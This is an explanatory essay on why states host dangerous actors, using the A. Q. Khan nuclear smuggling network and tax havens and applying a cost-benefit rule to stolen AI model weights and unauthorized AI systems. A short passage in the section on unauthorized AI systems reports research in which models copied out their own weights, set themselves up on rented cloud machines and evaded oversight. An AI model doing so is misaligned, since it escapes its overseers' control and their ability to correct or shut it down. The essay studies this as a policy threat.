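# Why states outside a technology regime host dangerous actors, and what stops them

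## What a host state weighs before it takes a dangerous deal

In October 2003, American and British authorities stopped a German cargo ship carrying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from Dubai to Libya. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, Libya had been buying since 1997 from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the chief architect of Pakistan's bomb programme. Libya renounced nuclear weapons two months after the seizure.

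Governments that hold a dangerous technology usually try to limit who else has it, and some governments without it look for ways around those limits. Some buy from smugglers, as Libya did. Others shelter fugitives or armed groups, or sell foreigners the protection of their laws. Governments could now face the same choice over stolen AI models and AI systems that have escaped their owners' control.

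A technology regime is the set of treaties, export controls and informal supplier rules that decide who may have a technology and on what terms. The nuclear regime rests on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, and on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member states agree on what they will export and to whom. AI has only the beginnings of a regime, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) dates to the October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. An outsider state is one that other states deny the technology or the regime's benefits, whether or not it has signed the treaty.

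A host is a state that gives a dangerous actor territory or legal protection, buys from it, or deliberately chooses not to act against it. The actor, called the guest, may be a smuggler, an armed group, a criminal gang, a tax evader, a thief of AI models or an AI system. Buying counts as hosting because a smuggler depends on buyers, so Libya was a host to Khan's network even though the network's workshops and offices were elsewhere.

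An active host decides to help its guest with arms, money, training or sanctuary. A passive host knows what the guest is doing and does not stop it, although it could act or has chosen not to acquire the means. An unwilling host tries to stop the guest and fails. *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman, 2005) makes these distinctions for terrorist groups and does not count unwilling hosts as sponsors. An outsider may struggle to tell passive hosts from unwilling ones, since a government that chooses not to act can plead ignorance or incapacity. Brookings' *The changing nature of state sponsorship of terrorism* contrasts Yemen's wilful inaction with Jordan, where terrorist cells operated despite a fierce campaign against them.

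### Treaty membership and access to the technology

Libya signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1975, but membership did not get it the equipment it wanted. In 1973 the French government blocked the sale of 20 calutrons, which are used to enrich uranium. France later cancelled a preliminary deal for a 600-megawatt reactor after other countries objected, and in 1984 the Belgian firm Belgonucleaire, under American pressure, turned down work on a Libyan power plant. NTI's *Iran Nuclear Overview* describes how American pressure on suppliers also made Iran, another NPT member, lose a research reactor, two power reactors and a uranium conversion plant that China had offered, as well as an agreement with Argentina on enrichment and heavy water facilities.

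India regained access to nuclear trade without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had lost that access in 1992, along with Pakistan and Israel, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to require full-scope safeguards, which means international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. In September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed to let trade with India resume (Squassoni 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps*).

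So "outsider" describes how suppliers treat a state, and the state may have given them reason to treat it that way. By many reports, Muammar Qadhafi began seeking a bomb soon after taking power in 1969, and Libya reportedly tried to buy one from China in 1970, before any of the refusals above. The refusals therefore did not create Libya's interest in a bomb, and at most changed where it tried to buy one.

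### Model weights, compute and unauthorized AI systems

A current AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its work well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them as numbers learned from data that determine how the model processes what it receives. Training a leading model takes enormous spending on chips, data and research, but the result fits in a file. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would cope with AI threats, quotes security researchers who judge that a thief could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

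Someone who steals an AI model's weights still needs compute, meaning the specialized chips, power supply and networking required to train or run a model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible agreements, a violator who wanted to automate restricted AI research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough model. A state with the weights but no chips would be in a position somewhat like Libya's when it received drawings for a nuclear weapon from Khan's network. Libya later told inspectors that it had nobody competent to evaluate them.

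An unauthorized AI system is one that runs outside the control of anyone entitled to run it. A thief may be operating it, or it may be operating by itself. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites research in which large models showed some potential to operate by themselves, including copying out their own weights, setting themselves up on rented cloud machines and evading oversight. It also points out that defence planning has always assumed human opponents. A person could also deliberately set a system running by itself, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one individual who releases a capable AI agent without safeguards would be enough.

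The term is wider than "loss of control", which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves for systems over which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an unauthorized system's owners could readily shut it down with the host state's permission, it has not reached that stage, though whether it does may depend on the host.

### The decision rule

A government offered such a guest can set what it would gain against what it would risk. It accepts if

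V + M − pC − K > 0

where V is the value of the technology to the host, M the money, p the chance of exposure, C the penalty on exposure (including any benefits of membership the host would lose) and K the harm the guest may do to the host itself. All the amounts are in the same units, and pC is the penalty weighted by how likely it is.

V, the value of the technology to the host, depends on what the host can do with it. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, judges that Libya's scientific and industrial base was too weak for Khan's "short cuts" to bring it appreciably closer to a nuclear weapon. M, the money the host receives, is negative when the host is the customer, since it pays. When a guest brings no technology, V is the value of whatever else it offers. Al-Qaeda, for instance, trained fighters for causes that Pakistan backed in Kashmir and Afghanistan.

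Exposing a host requires attribution, which means establishing who was responsible and who helped, with enough confidence to act on it. A passive host has an advantage over an active one here because its excuses are hard to disprove.

K is separate from p because a guest can turn on its host whether or not anyone abroad finds out. Byman's account of Saudi Arabia suggests that K can matter a great deal. American pressure after the attacks of 11 September 2001 made it harder for the Saudi government to tolerate al-Qaeda's fundraisers, and it began to cooperate more. It stepped up its efforts far more sharply after May 2003, when attacks inside the kingdom killed 34 people. In Pakistan, however, al-Qaeda repeatedly tried to assassinate President Pervez Musharraf after he had turned against it. Evicting a guest can itself be dangerous, so a state that already has one may leave it alone out of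 fear. The rule as written therefore fits the decision to let a guest in better than the decision to throw one out.

Suppose a smuggler offers the same deal to two states, with V = 10, M = 2, p = 0.5 and K = 3. One is a member of the regime in good standing and has trade, aid and lawful technology to lose, so C = 40. The other is an outsider that already goes without most of these, so C = 10.

- Member: 10 + 2 − (0.5 × 40) − 3 = −11. It refuses.
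- Outsider: 10 + 2 − (0.5 × 10) − 3 = +4. It accepts.

The two states want the technology equally and run the same risk of discovery. They differ only in what discovery would cost them.

Now suppose the regime admits the outsider and gives it benefits worth B, which it would lose if the deal were exposed. The penalty rises to 10 + B, and the deal's expected value becomes 4 − 0.5B. The state is indifferent when B is 8 and refuses when B is higher. This threshold is double the original surplus of 4 because the state has only a 50% chance of being exposed and losing the benefits.

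A regime that is less likely to detect cheating therefore has to offer its members much larger benefits to make them refuse a deal. If p drops to 0.25, the benefits have to exceed 26. At p = 0.2, even the member with C = 40 accepts, by a margin of 1.

A benefit must also be one the state would lose on exposure, or it adds nothing to C. The waiver for India came close to this problem. Squassoni notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not specify that trade would stop if India tested another nuclear weapon, while American law required a cutoff of American exports unless the president waived it. After a test, India could have lost American exports and kept its other suppliers.

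In *Proliferation Rings* (2004), Braun and Chyba studied developing countries that traded nuclear and missile technology among themselves. They concluded, without a formal model, that the nuclear regime gave potential proliferators a "skewed" set of incentives. They wanted the regime to increase the benefits of adherence, reduce the burdens, and make clear what a state would lose by leaving.

All of this assumes a government that weighs the risks and benefits and wants to avoid the penalty. Byman (2012), in *Why do states support terrorism?*, finds that states seeking an advantage over their neighbours may drop a terrorist group when supporting it becomes too damaging. Regimes trying to spread an ideology respond much less to threats or offers, and pressure may even make them more likely to help terrorists. For these regimes, a larger penalty (C) could be an attraction. Hendrycks and colleagues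 go further in the case of AI, grouping "small pariah states" with terrorist groups. They call such actors less predictable than great powers and would limit what they can do rather than rely on deterrence. That seems too sweeping for pariah states in general. NTI's list of probable reasons for Libya's change of course includes decades of sanctions, slow and expensive progress, and the seizure of the ship, which correspond fairly closely to C, V and p.

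### Five views of which term decides

Explanations of why states host dangerous actors differ mainly in the part of the rule they treat as decisive.

| View | Where the evidence is best | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion creates willing buyers | The nuclear black market | C is low, because an outsider has little left to lose |
| Hosting is a business | Tax havens | M is high relative to the host's other income |
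| A powerful protector decides | Sanctions evasion and ransomware (extortion by locking victims' computers) | A stronger state shields the host and so lowers C |
| Hosts are often weak or divided | Safe havens for terrorists | There is no single decision-maker to apply the rule |
| Fear of retaliation rules out the worst deals | The record of deterrence | C is so large that nothing outweighs it |

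Each of these explanations can be true of some hosts, and more than one may be true of the same host. It is harder to tell how well they apply to AI, because each was developed from cases in which the guest differed in an important way from a stolen model or an unauthorized system.

Nuclear traffickers have to ship bulky centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, traces the cargo of the BBC China, the ship in the Libyan case, from Dubai through the Suez Canal to an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. An AI model's weights can be sent across a border over a network connection, and a thief can sell the same file repeatedly. AI chips are more like nuclear material because they are physical, hard to make and possible to count. Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium for much this reason. A black market in weights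 could therefore be much harder to intercept than Khan's, but its customers could still be short of the hardware they needed.

Tax havens are a poor model for hosting a dangerous actor. They mainly sell legal protection, which takes little equipment to supply, and a client hiding money has no interest in harming the place where it is hidden. A state that took in a powerful AI system would have to supply it with chips and electricity, and the risk of the system harming its host might be the largest factor in the state's decision.

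When a protector or host covers for a criminal gang, somebody can usually arrest the gang's members if they become a nuisance. Nobody could control an AI system with copies in several countries that way. Protectors might therefore be more reluctant to cover for such a system than for human criminals, though a protector confident that it could use the system might be more willing.

Weak states need a different adjustment. An armed group can live in mountains that the government does not control, but such territory seldom has the steady power and cooling that large numbers of chips need. A smaller AI system, however, could run on rented machines in a well-governed country without officials there knowing. That country would be neither weak nor, in the sense defined above, passive.

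The most obvious gap is in deterrence. No government has settled how it would respond to the theft of a model's weights, whereas everyone has some idea of what would follow a nuclear attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the lack of a deterrence strategy as a significant gap and calls for the United States to commit itself credibly to specific responses, such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. A state offered stolen weights today would have to guess at the penalty for accepting them (C). It would also have to guess at its chance of being identified (p), and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted attacks to be harder to trace to whoever ordered them.

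## The view that exclusion creates willing buyers: the nuclear black market

Supplier controls work by leaving a would-be buyer with no lawful seller. On the exclusion view, they also create customers for smugglers. A government that still wants the technology will value a smuggler's offer more highly if nobody else will sell to it, which raises V in the decision rule. Years of refusals also leave it with less trade and goodwill to lose if the deal is discovered, which lowers C.

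Braun and Chyba studied the most worrying version of this, "proliferation rings" in which developing countries with different strengths trade with one another. One might offer missiles and another centrifuges. As the members learned to make more of the equipment themselves, they would need the established suppliers less, and export controls would eventually stop mattering. Trade within a ring would also make a bomb cheaper and quicker to get.

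Controls may have helped create the sellers too. *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies reviewed by Mian (2007), attributes the rise of private nuclear suppliers to four decades of tighter limits on sales between governments. It concludes that somebody will probably sell if buyers are determined and the price is high enough.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, also reasons from supply and demand but is much more favourable to controls. When suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against each other to get lower prices and looser conditions. The buyer loses this advantage if the great powers can organize the suppliers into a cartel with common rules. Gheorghe counts seven new nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 1974, when Washington and Moscow were too hostile to regulate the market together. The two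 powers began to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, and two more nuclear-armed states appeared between then and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea joined the list and South Africa left it.

Those figures fit Gheorghe's argument, though other things changed over the same years, including the arrival of the NPT. The figures also don't show how much the black market mattered, because Gheorghe counts only states as suppliers and only sales of whole facilities, whereas A. Q. Khan's network was a private or semi-private business that dealt largely in parts. Gheorghe thinks smuggling helped Pakistan and North Korea build weapons, but considers the black market much weaker than the legal one. Her view and Braun and Chyba's could both be right, since exclusion might make a few states more willing to deal with smugglers while making it much harder for them to get a bomb.

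### How Pakistan's buying network began to export

A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Enriched to around 5%, uranium can fuel a power station. The same machines can keep enriching it until it is fit for a weapon.

Pakistan wanted a bomb after India defeated it in 1971 and it lost the territory that became Bangladesh. Khan was then starting work in the Netherlands, where he translated documents for Urenco, a European enrichment company. The BBC correspondent Gordon Corera tells the story in the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006). Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering to help, and officials told him to go back and get what plans he could. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of archive material on the affair, describes how Urenco let him take the documents home. He also asked colleagues to photograph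 centrifuge drawings for him. He lost his place on the centrifuge project in 1975 because of security worries, and left for Pakistan the same year with design information and a list of the firms that made the components.

The list was probably as useful as the designs, because Pakistan's own industry was too weak to make centrifuges. Khan's buyers went to Urenco's suppliers and offered well over the asking price. They also buried important items in long lists of useless ones, and bought samples together with the means to copy them, according to *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* (Boureston and Russell, 2009). In 1981 American officials at Kennedy Airport seized a package of zirconium, a metal with nuclear uses, labeled as mountaineering equipment. Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier and old friend of Khan's, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies.

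By the mid-1980s Khan and his associates had begun offering the designs to other countries. They already had the suppliers and shipping routes, and later they also had surplus stock, because Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge, the P1, with a faster model, the P2. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) lists profit, more business for Khan's foreign partners, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls among the motives.

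Corera gives most weight to Khan's hostility to the idea of an exclusive nuclear club, which he had hated since Western governments tried to stop him in the late 1970s. Khan could have got rich on kickbacks from Pakistan's own programme without the risks of exporting. If that is right, exclusion helped to create the best-known seller as well as his buyers. Exclusion doesn't explain the European businessmen who, in Corera's view, largely drove the first export deal, because their own countries were inside the regime. Money is the simpler explanation for most of them.

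### Iran: designs, then used machines

In that first deal, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs at a meeting in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Khan did not attend and received less than a quarter of the money. Iran later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, that it had taken centrifuge designs and samples but not the part of the offer about making weapon components.

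Iran then tried to buy parts on its own, struggled, and went back to the network in about 1993. In 1994 and 1995 B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who managed much of the network's money, sold it two containers of surplus Pakistani P1 equipment. Braun and Chyba, citing Malaysian police, put the price of this shipment at $3 million as well. Either Iran paid the same amount twice or one payment has been attributed to two deals.

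*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein 2005) puts the network's exports to Iran in the mid-1990s at 500 P1 centrifuges. That many P1s could produce about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for a bomb in a year. Iran also received drawings for the P2 centrifuge by 1996, and it reported 13 meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999. These purchases gave Iran a start on a centrifuge industry, but it still had to build most of that industry itself.

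### North Korea: a trade for missiles?

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its production of plutonium, which gave it a reason to look for a way to make a bomb from uranium instead. Pakistan wanted missiles and was short of hard currency. Braun and Chyba cite unnamed officials from Pakistan, South Korea and the United States who said North Korea supplied Pakistan with plans for its Nodong missile from as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version, the Ghauri-1, in April 1998, and that year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge blueprints and components to North Korea.

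Braun and Chyba, like Corera, treat Pakistan's transfer of centrifuges to North Korea as barter for missiles. The two countries' needs and the timing fit this account but don't prove it. Pakistan's government has described its contacts with North Korea as cooperation on conventional weapons and denied any official nuclear trade. In April 2004 it released parts of a confession in which Khan attested to the transfer, but Khan also maintained that he had acted alone. If the government knew nothing, it presumably paid for its missiles some other way. Corera thinks Pakistani officials had a good idea of what was going on, which would make barter much more likely.

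North Korea also seems to have been a seller in the nuclear trade. In February 2001 it reportedly sent Libya 1.7 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. This shipment from one of Khan's customers to another is about as close as the evidence comes to the kind of ring that Braun and Chyba feared.

### Libya: an order for the whole plant

Libya wanted far more than Iran had bought. It began in 1997 with 20 assembled P1 centrifuges, followed by another 200 and equipment to feed gas in and draw it out. Two P2s came in 2000, one of which lacked the coating to resist corrosion by the gas. By then Libya had ordered 10,000 P2s, enough to make highly enriched uranium for more than ten bombs a year, and a manufacturing centre called Workshop 1001 to make spare parts and more machines.

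In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya also received bomb documents, including drawings for nearly all of a weapon that appeared to be a Chinese warhead tested in 1966. The weapon would have weighed about 500 kilograms and been too big for Libya's Scud missiles.

Estimates of what the network charged vary. Braun and Chyba report that Libyan purchases brought it about $100 million, and also cite a press account of a CIA assessment that put a package of centrifuge technology, uranium gas and warhead designs at $60 million. The two figures may cover different goods. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network* (MacCalman, 2016) gives a range of millions to hundreds of millions of dollars for everything the network offered.

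Each P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order called for about a million parts. The network spread the work across several countries. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made stationary aluminium components, about 15% of the total, and its owners seem not to have known what the network was doing. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies. In South Africa, Tradefin Engineering built the gas-handling system and tried and failed to make the P2's steel rotors. Most of the tools for Workshop 1001 came from or through Spain and Italy. Parts went to Dubai with false papers about who would use them, and the network repacked them there for Libya.

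The outsiders in these arrangements seem to have remained dependent on the established suppliers. Libya depended on Khan's network, which depended on European machine tools and on engineers who had worked for firms around Urenco. Even Pakistan, after some thirty years, still needed foreign spare parts and special materials in 2006. Such a ring weakens export controls, but its members remain exposed to them.

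### The seizure of the BBC China

American and British intelligence agencies had a reasonably good idea of the Libyan deal from about 2000, but acting on it was harder. According to Corera, they considered sabotaging factories in Malaysia and ruled it out. Khan was also a national hero in Pakistan, whose help Washington wanted against al-Qaeda.

Intelligence agencies diverted the ship BBC China to Italy in October 2003, when it was carrying components for several thousand P2 centrifuges. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the agencies had followed the parts from the factory. But they missed motors and frequency converters from Turkey that were on the same ship. Investigators found these only when it docked in Tripoli in March 2004.

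A few weeks after Libya renounced its programme, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, warned Pakistan's president that Washington was about to go public, and Pakistan took Khan into custody. He received a conditional pardon and was placed under house arrest.

### Does exclusion explain who bought?

NPT members have bought from nuclear smugglers, so the simple version of the view, that only countries outside the treaty do, is wrong. Iran and Libya were members throughout their dealings with Khan, and North Korea had not yet left when his laboratory reportedly began to supply it. Pakistan, where the goods came from, never joined.

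The view fits the cases better if a state counts as excluded when suppliers refuse to deal with it, because Iran and Libya then qualify. But suppliers refused largely because they suspected both governments of wanting a bomb, and a government that wants a bomb has reason to go to smugglers whether or not suppliers exclude it. Wanting a bomb could therefore explain most of the apparent link between exclusion and smuggling.

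Pakistan fits awkwardly for a different reason, since it had a great deal to lose. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 over its nuclear programme. Mian recounts that nine months later, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington offered to waive the sanctions and provide hundreds of millions of dollars. Pakistan's C was low in practice because Washington had other priorities and didn't impose the penalty. This case seems closer to the view that a protector decides.

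The failed offers are a better test, and the offer to Iraq is the best documented. In October 1990 Iraq was trying to build a bomb, had just occupied Kuwait and was under a UN embargo. It probably had as little international standing left to lose as any state. On 6 October its intelligence service told the weapons programme about a visitor who claimed to represent Khan. The visitor had offered bomb designs, help with enriching uranium and building the weapon, and materials from Western Europe through a company in Dubai.

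The weapons programme's officials suspected a sting operation, because Pakistan was an American ally. They advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample anyway. Former leaders of the programme later told UN inspectors that no sample arrived, and the Gulf War began about three months after the offer. The inspectors learned of the offer only in 1995, when they found the documents at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law after he defected. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any such offer.

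Iraq hesitated rather than refusing outright, and Albright and Hinderstein think it may have run out of time. It also had less reason to trust a stranger's offer of centrifuge technology, because it had found its own suppliers in Germany. One of them, the engineer Karl Heinz Schaab, sold it classified centrifuge blueprints for $40,000, and his sales to Iraq came to about $1 million in all.

Iraq suspected that the seller might be a spy. The decision rule also handles this risk badly, because p, the chance of exposure, most naturally means the chance that a customs officer or a spy will discover a deal between two willing parties. An isolated government has few ways of checking who it is dealing with, so exclusion can make it both keener to buy and more afraid to buy. In Libya's case that fear would have been justified, since Western agencies were watching the network well before most of the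 P2 parts arrived.

Much less is known about Egypt and Syria. Egypt reportedly turned the network down, and nobody has given a reason. A refusal would fit the exclusion view, since Egypt had a peace treaty with Israel and a great deal of American aid to protect, but that motive is a guess. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that Khan's middlemen offered help to Syria but never supplied any. Albright and Hinderstein warned in 2005 that this was still open to question. Syria later obtained a reactor with North Korean help, so it shouldn't be counted as a state with no interest in illicit suppliers.

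Exclusion is far more common than smuggling. Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003 and confessed to supplying three customers. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts only nine states that are known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining the NPT. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and very few of them could easily buy an enrichment plant. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the view makes. Exclusion affects where a government looks for the technology once it wants a bomb, but it is a poor predictor of which governments will want one.

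### What the buyers got for their money

Khan's customers fared very differently.

| Buyer | What the network supplied | What the buyer had made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | About 220 P1s, two P2s, many P2 parts, workshop equipment and bomb drawings | No working enrichment plant when the programme ended in December 2003 |
| Iran | P1 designs and samples, about 500 used P1s, P2 drawings | A test run of ten linked centrifuges in August 2003, and about 19,000 machines by 2014 |
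| North Korea | Centrifuge designs, probably a few sample machines, lists of suppliers | Home-made parts for P2-type machines, probably by 2009 |

One common explanation for such differences is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Montgomery's examples include riding a bicycle, programming a computer and designing nuclear weapons. A centrifuge drawing gives the dimensions of a rotor and the metal to use. It usually doesn't include why the designers chose that metal or how they arrived at those dimensions, and without this knowledge an engineer will find it hard to work out why a machine keeps breaking.

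Montgomery argues that outside help can slow a nuclear programme, a case he first made in a 2013 chapter called "Stop Helping Me". The states that ask for help are often those least able to use it, because they lack engineers, factories and competent management. The help may also commit them to a technology too difficult for them.

Khan's network is a demanding test of this because its help seems so obviously to have worked. Yet the plans Khan stole were incomplete and inaccurate, and were for a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They described a centrifuge with several rotor sections joined by flexible bellows. Such a machine is "supercritical", meaning it must pass through speeds at which the rotor vibrates violently before reaching its working speed. Pakistan had been planning a simpler, single-rotor machine that stayed below those speeds. It switched to Khan's design and had to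 change all its enrichment plans.

Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, according to an estimate that Montgomery takes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. Countries that developed simple centrifuges by themselves took two years on average. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because Pakistan was building a harder machine and had a weaker industrial base than some of the other countries, such as Sweden and Italy. The relevant comparison is with the time Pakistan would have needed to develop the simple design, which nobody knows.

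Foreign help also made nuclear programmes easier to detect and sabotage. Because the customers were all working from the same few designs, they needed the same distinctive parts, which intelligence agencies could look for. North Korea, for example, bought aluminium tubes for about 4,000 centrifuges from a German company, with papers that named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the recipient. The authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the design helped in sabotaging Iran's centrifuges, including with the computer virus Stuxnet.

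Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, appears to take the opposite position, arguing that almost any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could catch. Citing this work, Jenkins reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives Kemp's figure as 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The two counts may be based on slightly different tests.

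*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run off a single diesel generator and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. Researchers at Union Carbide had reached a similar view in a once-secret report for the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, they concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small secret plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

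Montgomery and Kemp disagree less than these summaries suggest. Kemp accepts that a state has to know how to run a research and development programme, and told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that their own political and bureaucratic institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Montgomery also blames poor management. They disagree about how many countries have this problem. Kemp expects it to stop only a few future attempts, whereas Montgomery thinks the barriers to using a sensitive technology are generally high.

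Khan's customers may have made a bad bargain. If Kemp is right, a capable state could have built a simple centrifuge without him, and if Montgomery is right, a weak state couldn't do much with what he sold. Montgomery thinks they bought anyway because they doubted their own industries and hoped for a quick route to a bomb. If so, the black market attracts the customers least able to use its goods, and we can't infer much from their failures about what a more competent buyer could do.

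Libya is the clearest failure, but it gave up its programme before the plant was built. Albright and Hinderstein believed that it could have assembled the plant in four or five years if it had carried on and nobody had exposed the network. SIPRI's doubts about Libya's industrial base seem better founded. By December 2003 Libya had received none of the P2's steel rotor tubes or bellows, which are among the hardest parts to make, and the network's South African workshop had already failed to produce the rotors. If the network couldn't make a component, the job might have fallen to Libya's own Workshop 1001, leaving Libya to do the most difficult work after paying the network to do it.

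Albright and Hinderstein disagree more sharply with Montgomery about Iran. They think Iran would probably not have mastered centrifuges without Khan, and that his drawings let it skip many difficult research steps. Montgomery counts Iran among the countries that Khan's help slowed down. The dates give Montgomery some support, because Iran first bought designs in 1987 and was testing only ten linked machines sixteen years later. But Khan's help may not have caused the delay, since Iran's secrecy and poor management would have slowed a home-grown design too. Iran also did eventually build thousands of centrifuges. It seems likely that Khan saved Iran some design work and that Iran then lost some or all of the time saved trying to make a poor machine run. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article on the CIA's website, supports a similar middle position, that a programme without the tacit knowledge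 will probably not stop but will fail more often in its early stages and cost more.

North Korea came closest to being the competent customer. It chose the better centrifuge design, the P2, and quickly began making the parts at home. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor programme, so Khan's help did not bring forward its first bomb, though it has probably increased the number of bombs North Korea could make since. Threat Beat's *Preventing an era of nuclear anarchy* describes North Korea's arsenal as still growing, while Iran's nuclear programme has suffered damage that it may or may not be able to repair.

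### What would settle it

To test whether exclusion creates willing buyers, researchers would need a full list of the governments Khan's network approached, with dates and answers. They could then compare states that wanted a bomb about equally but differed in their access to lawful nuclear trade. If those with better access turned Khan down more often, that would support the view. Such a list is hard to compile because the known cases came to light partly by luck, and governments that said no have had little reason to talk about it. When Albright and Hinderstein wrote in 2006, Pakistan had not let any foreign investigator question Khan directly, and he died in 2021.

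India may offer a more practical test. The dossier that Mian reviewed lists India among the countries that had used black and grey markets for nuclear technology. In 2008 India regained access to lawful nuclear trade through a waiver, without giving up its weapons. If exclusion had driven Indian buyers to those markets, their illicit purchases for civilian plants should have fallen sharply after 2008. The test does not apply to purchases for the weapons programme, because the waiver did not make those lawful.

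The dispute about what buyers gained depends mainly on Iran's case. Iranian engineers' records would show which design steps Khan's drawings replaced and how long the engineers spent correcting errors in the drawings. Montgomery is right only if correcting those errors took longer than developing a simple centrifuge from scratch would have.

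## The view that hosting is a business: tax havens

A tax haven is a country or territory that charges little or no tax and markets itself to foreigners who want to escape tax at home. Havens are the best evidence for the view that hosting is a business, meaning that governments host foreigners because they pay.

Exclusion doesn't explain tax havens well. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) counts Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland among the world's havens. All four are founding members of the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that has led the campaign against havens.

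A tax haven's guests bring it no dangerous technology (V) and rarely harm it (K), so under the decision rule it keeps hosting them as long as the money (M) exceeds the expected penalty (pC).

### Selling the power to make law

Only a state can make law for its territory, and it can sell foreigners the benefit of that power by offering them a low tax rate, bank secrecy or a flag for their ships. Palan (2002), in *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty*, argues that this trade grew out of attempts by lawyers and policymakers to reconcile state law, which stops at the border, with a world market that was quickly integrating. On this account, the rise in taxes and regulation after the Second World War had little to do with it.

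In an essay for History & Policy, Palan describes how havens developed the strategy piece by piece, often for reasons unrelated to its later use. Countries began to adopt comprehensive haven policies only after the First World War. The strategy depends on other states respecting a haven's right to write its own laws. Havens therefore differ as hosts from Libya and Iran, which were breaking a treaty they had joined.

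Small states gain most from the trade because the fees are large relative to their economies. Fees of $100 million a year would be 10% of a $1 billion economy but only 0.01% of a $1 trillion one. Registering a trust in the Cayman Islands cost only $500, plus $500 a year to keep it, yet licence fees from the offshore sector supplied about a third of the government's tax revenue in 2020. A small island also gives up less by not taxing capital, because it has little capital to tax, whereas a large country would lose revenue from all the capital already there.

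Slemrod (2008), in *Why Is Elvis on Burkina Faso Postage Stamps?*, tested the idea on three trades: stamps for foreign collectors, tax havens and money laundering. Salon's *Elvis lives! (On Burkina Faso postage stamps)* (2007) gives more examples from a draft of the paper, including Marilyn Monroe on the stamps of Chad and the X-Men on those of Mongolia. Most such stamps never reach the issuing country, which supplies little more than its name while a foreign agency designs, produces and markets them.

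Slemrod found that small countries were more likely to sell stamps and to be tax havens. Poorer countries were too, which fits the idea that governments sell their sovereignty when they struggle to raise money in other ways. Slemrod found less support for the idea that the risk of sanctions holds countries back. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to deter hosts, though Slemrod was writing before governments put serious pressure on havens in 2009.

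The evidence that poverty drives states to become tax havens is weaker than the evidence that size does, because havens are richer than other countries on average. Some may have been poor when they started and grown rich on the business. Between 1982 and 1999, haven economies grew by 3.3% a year per person, compared with 1.4% for the world.

### Why customers want a well-governed host

In *Which countries become tax havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2009) examined what distinguishes the roughly 15% of countries that are havens. They took a list of 41 havens from earlier research and found governance scores for 33 of them. Each country's score was the average of up to five measures: voice and accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption. They left out a sixth measure, regulatory quality, because some of the surveys behind it included questions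 about taxes.

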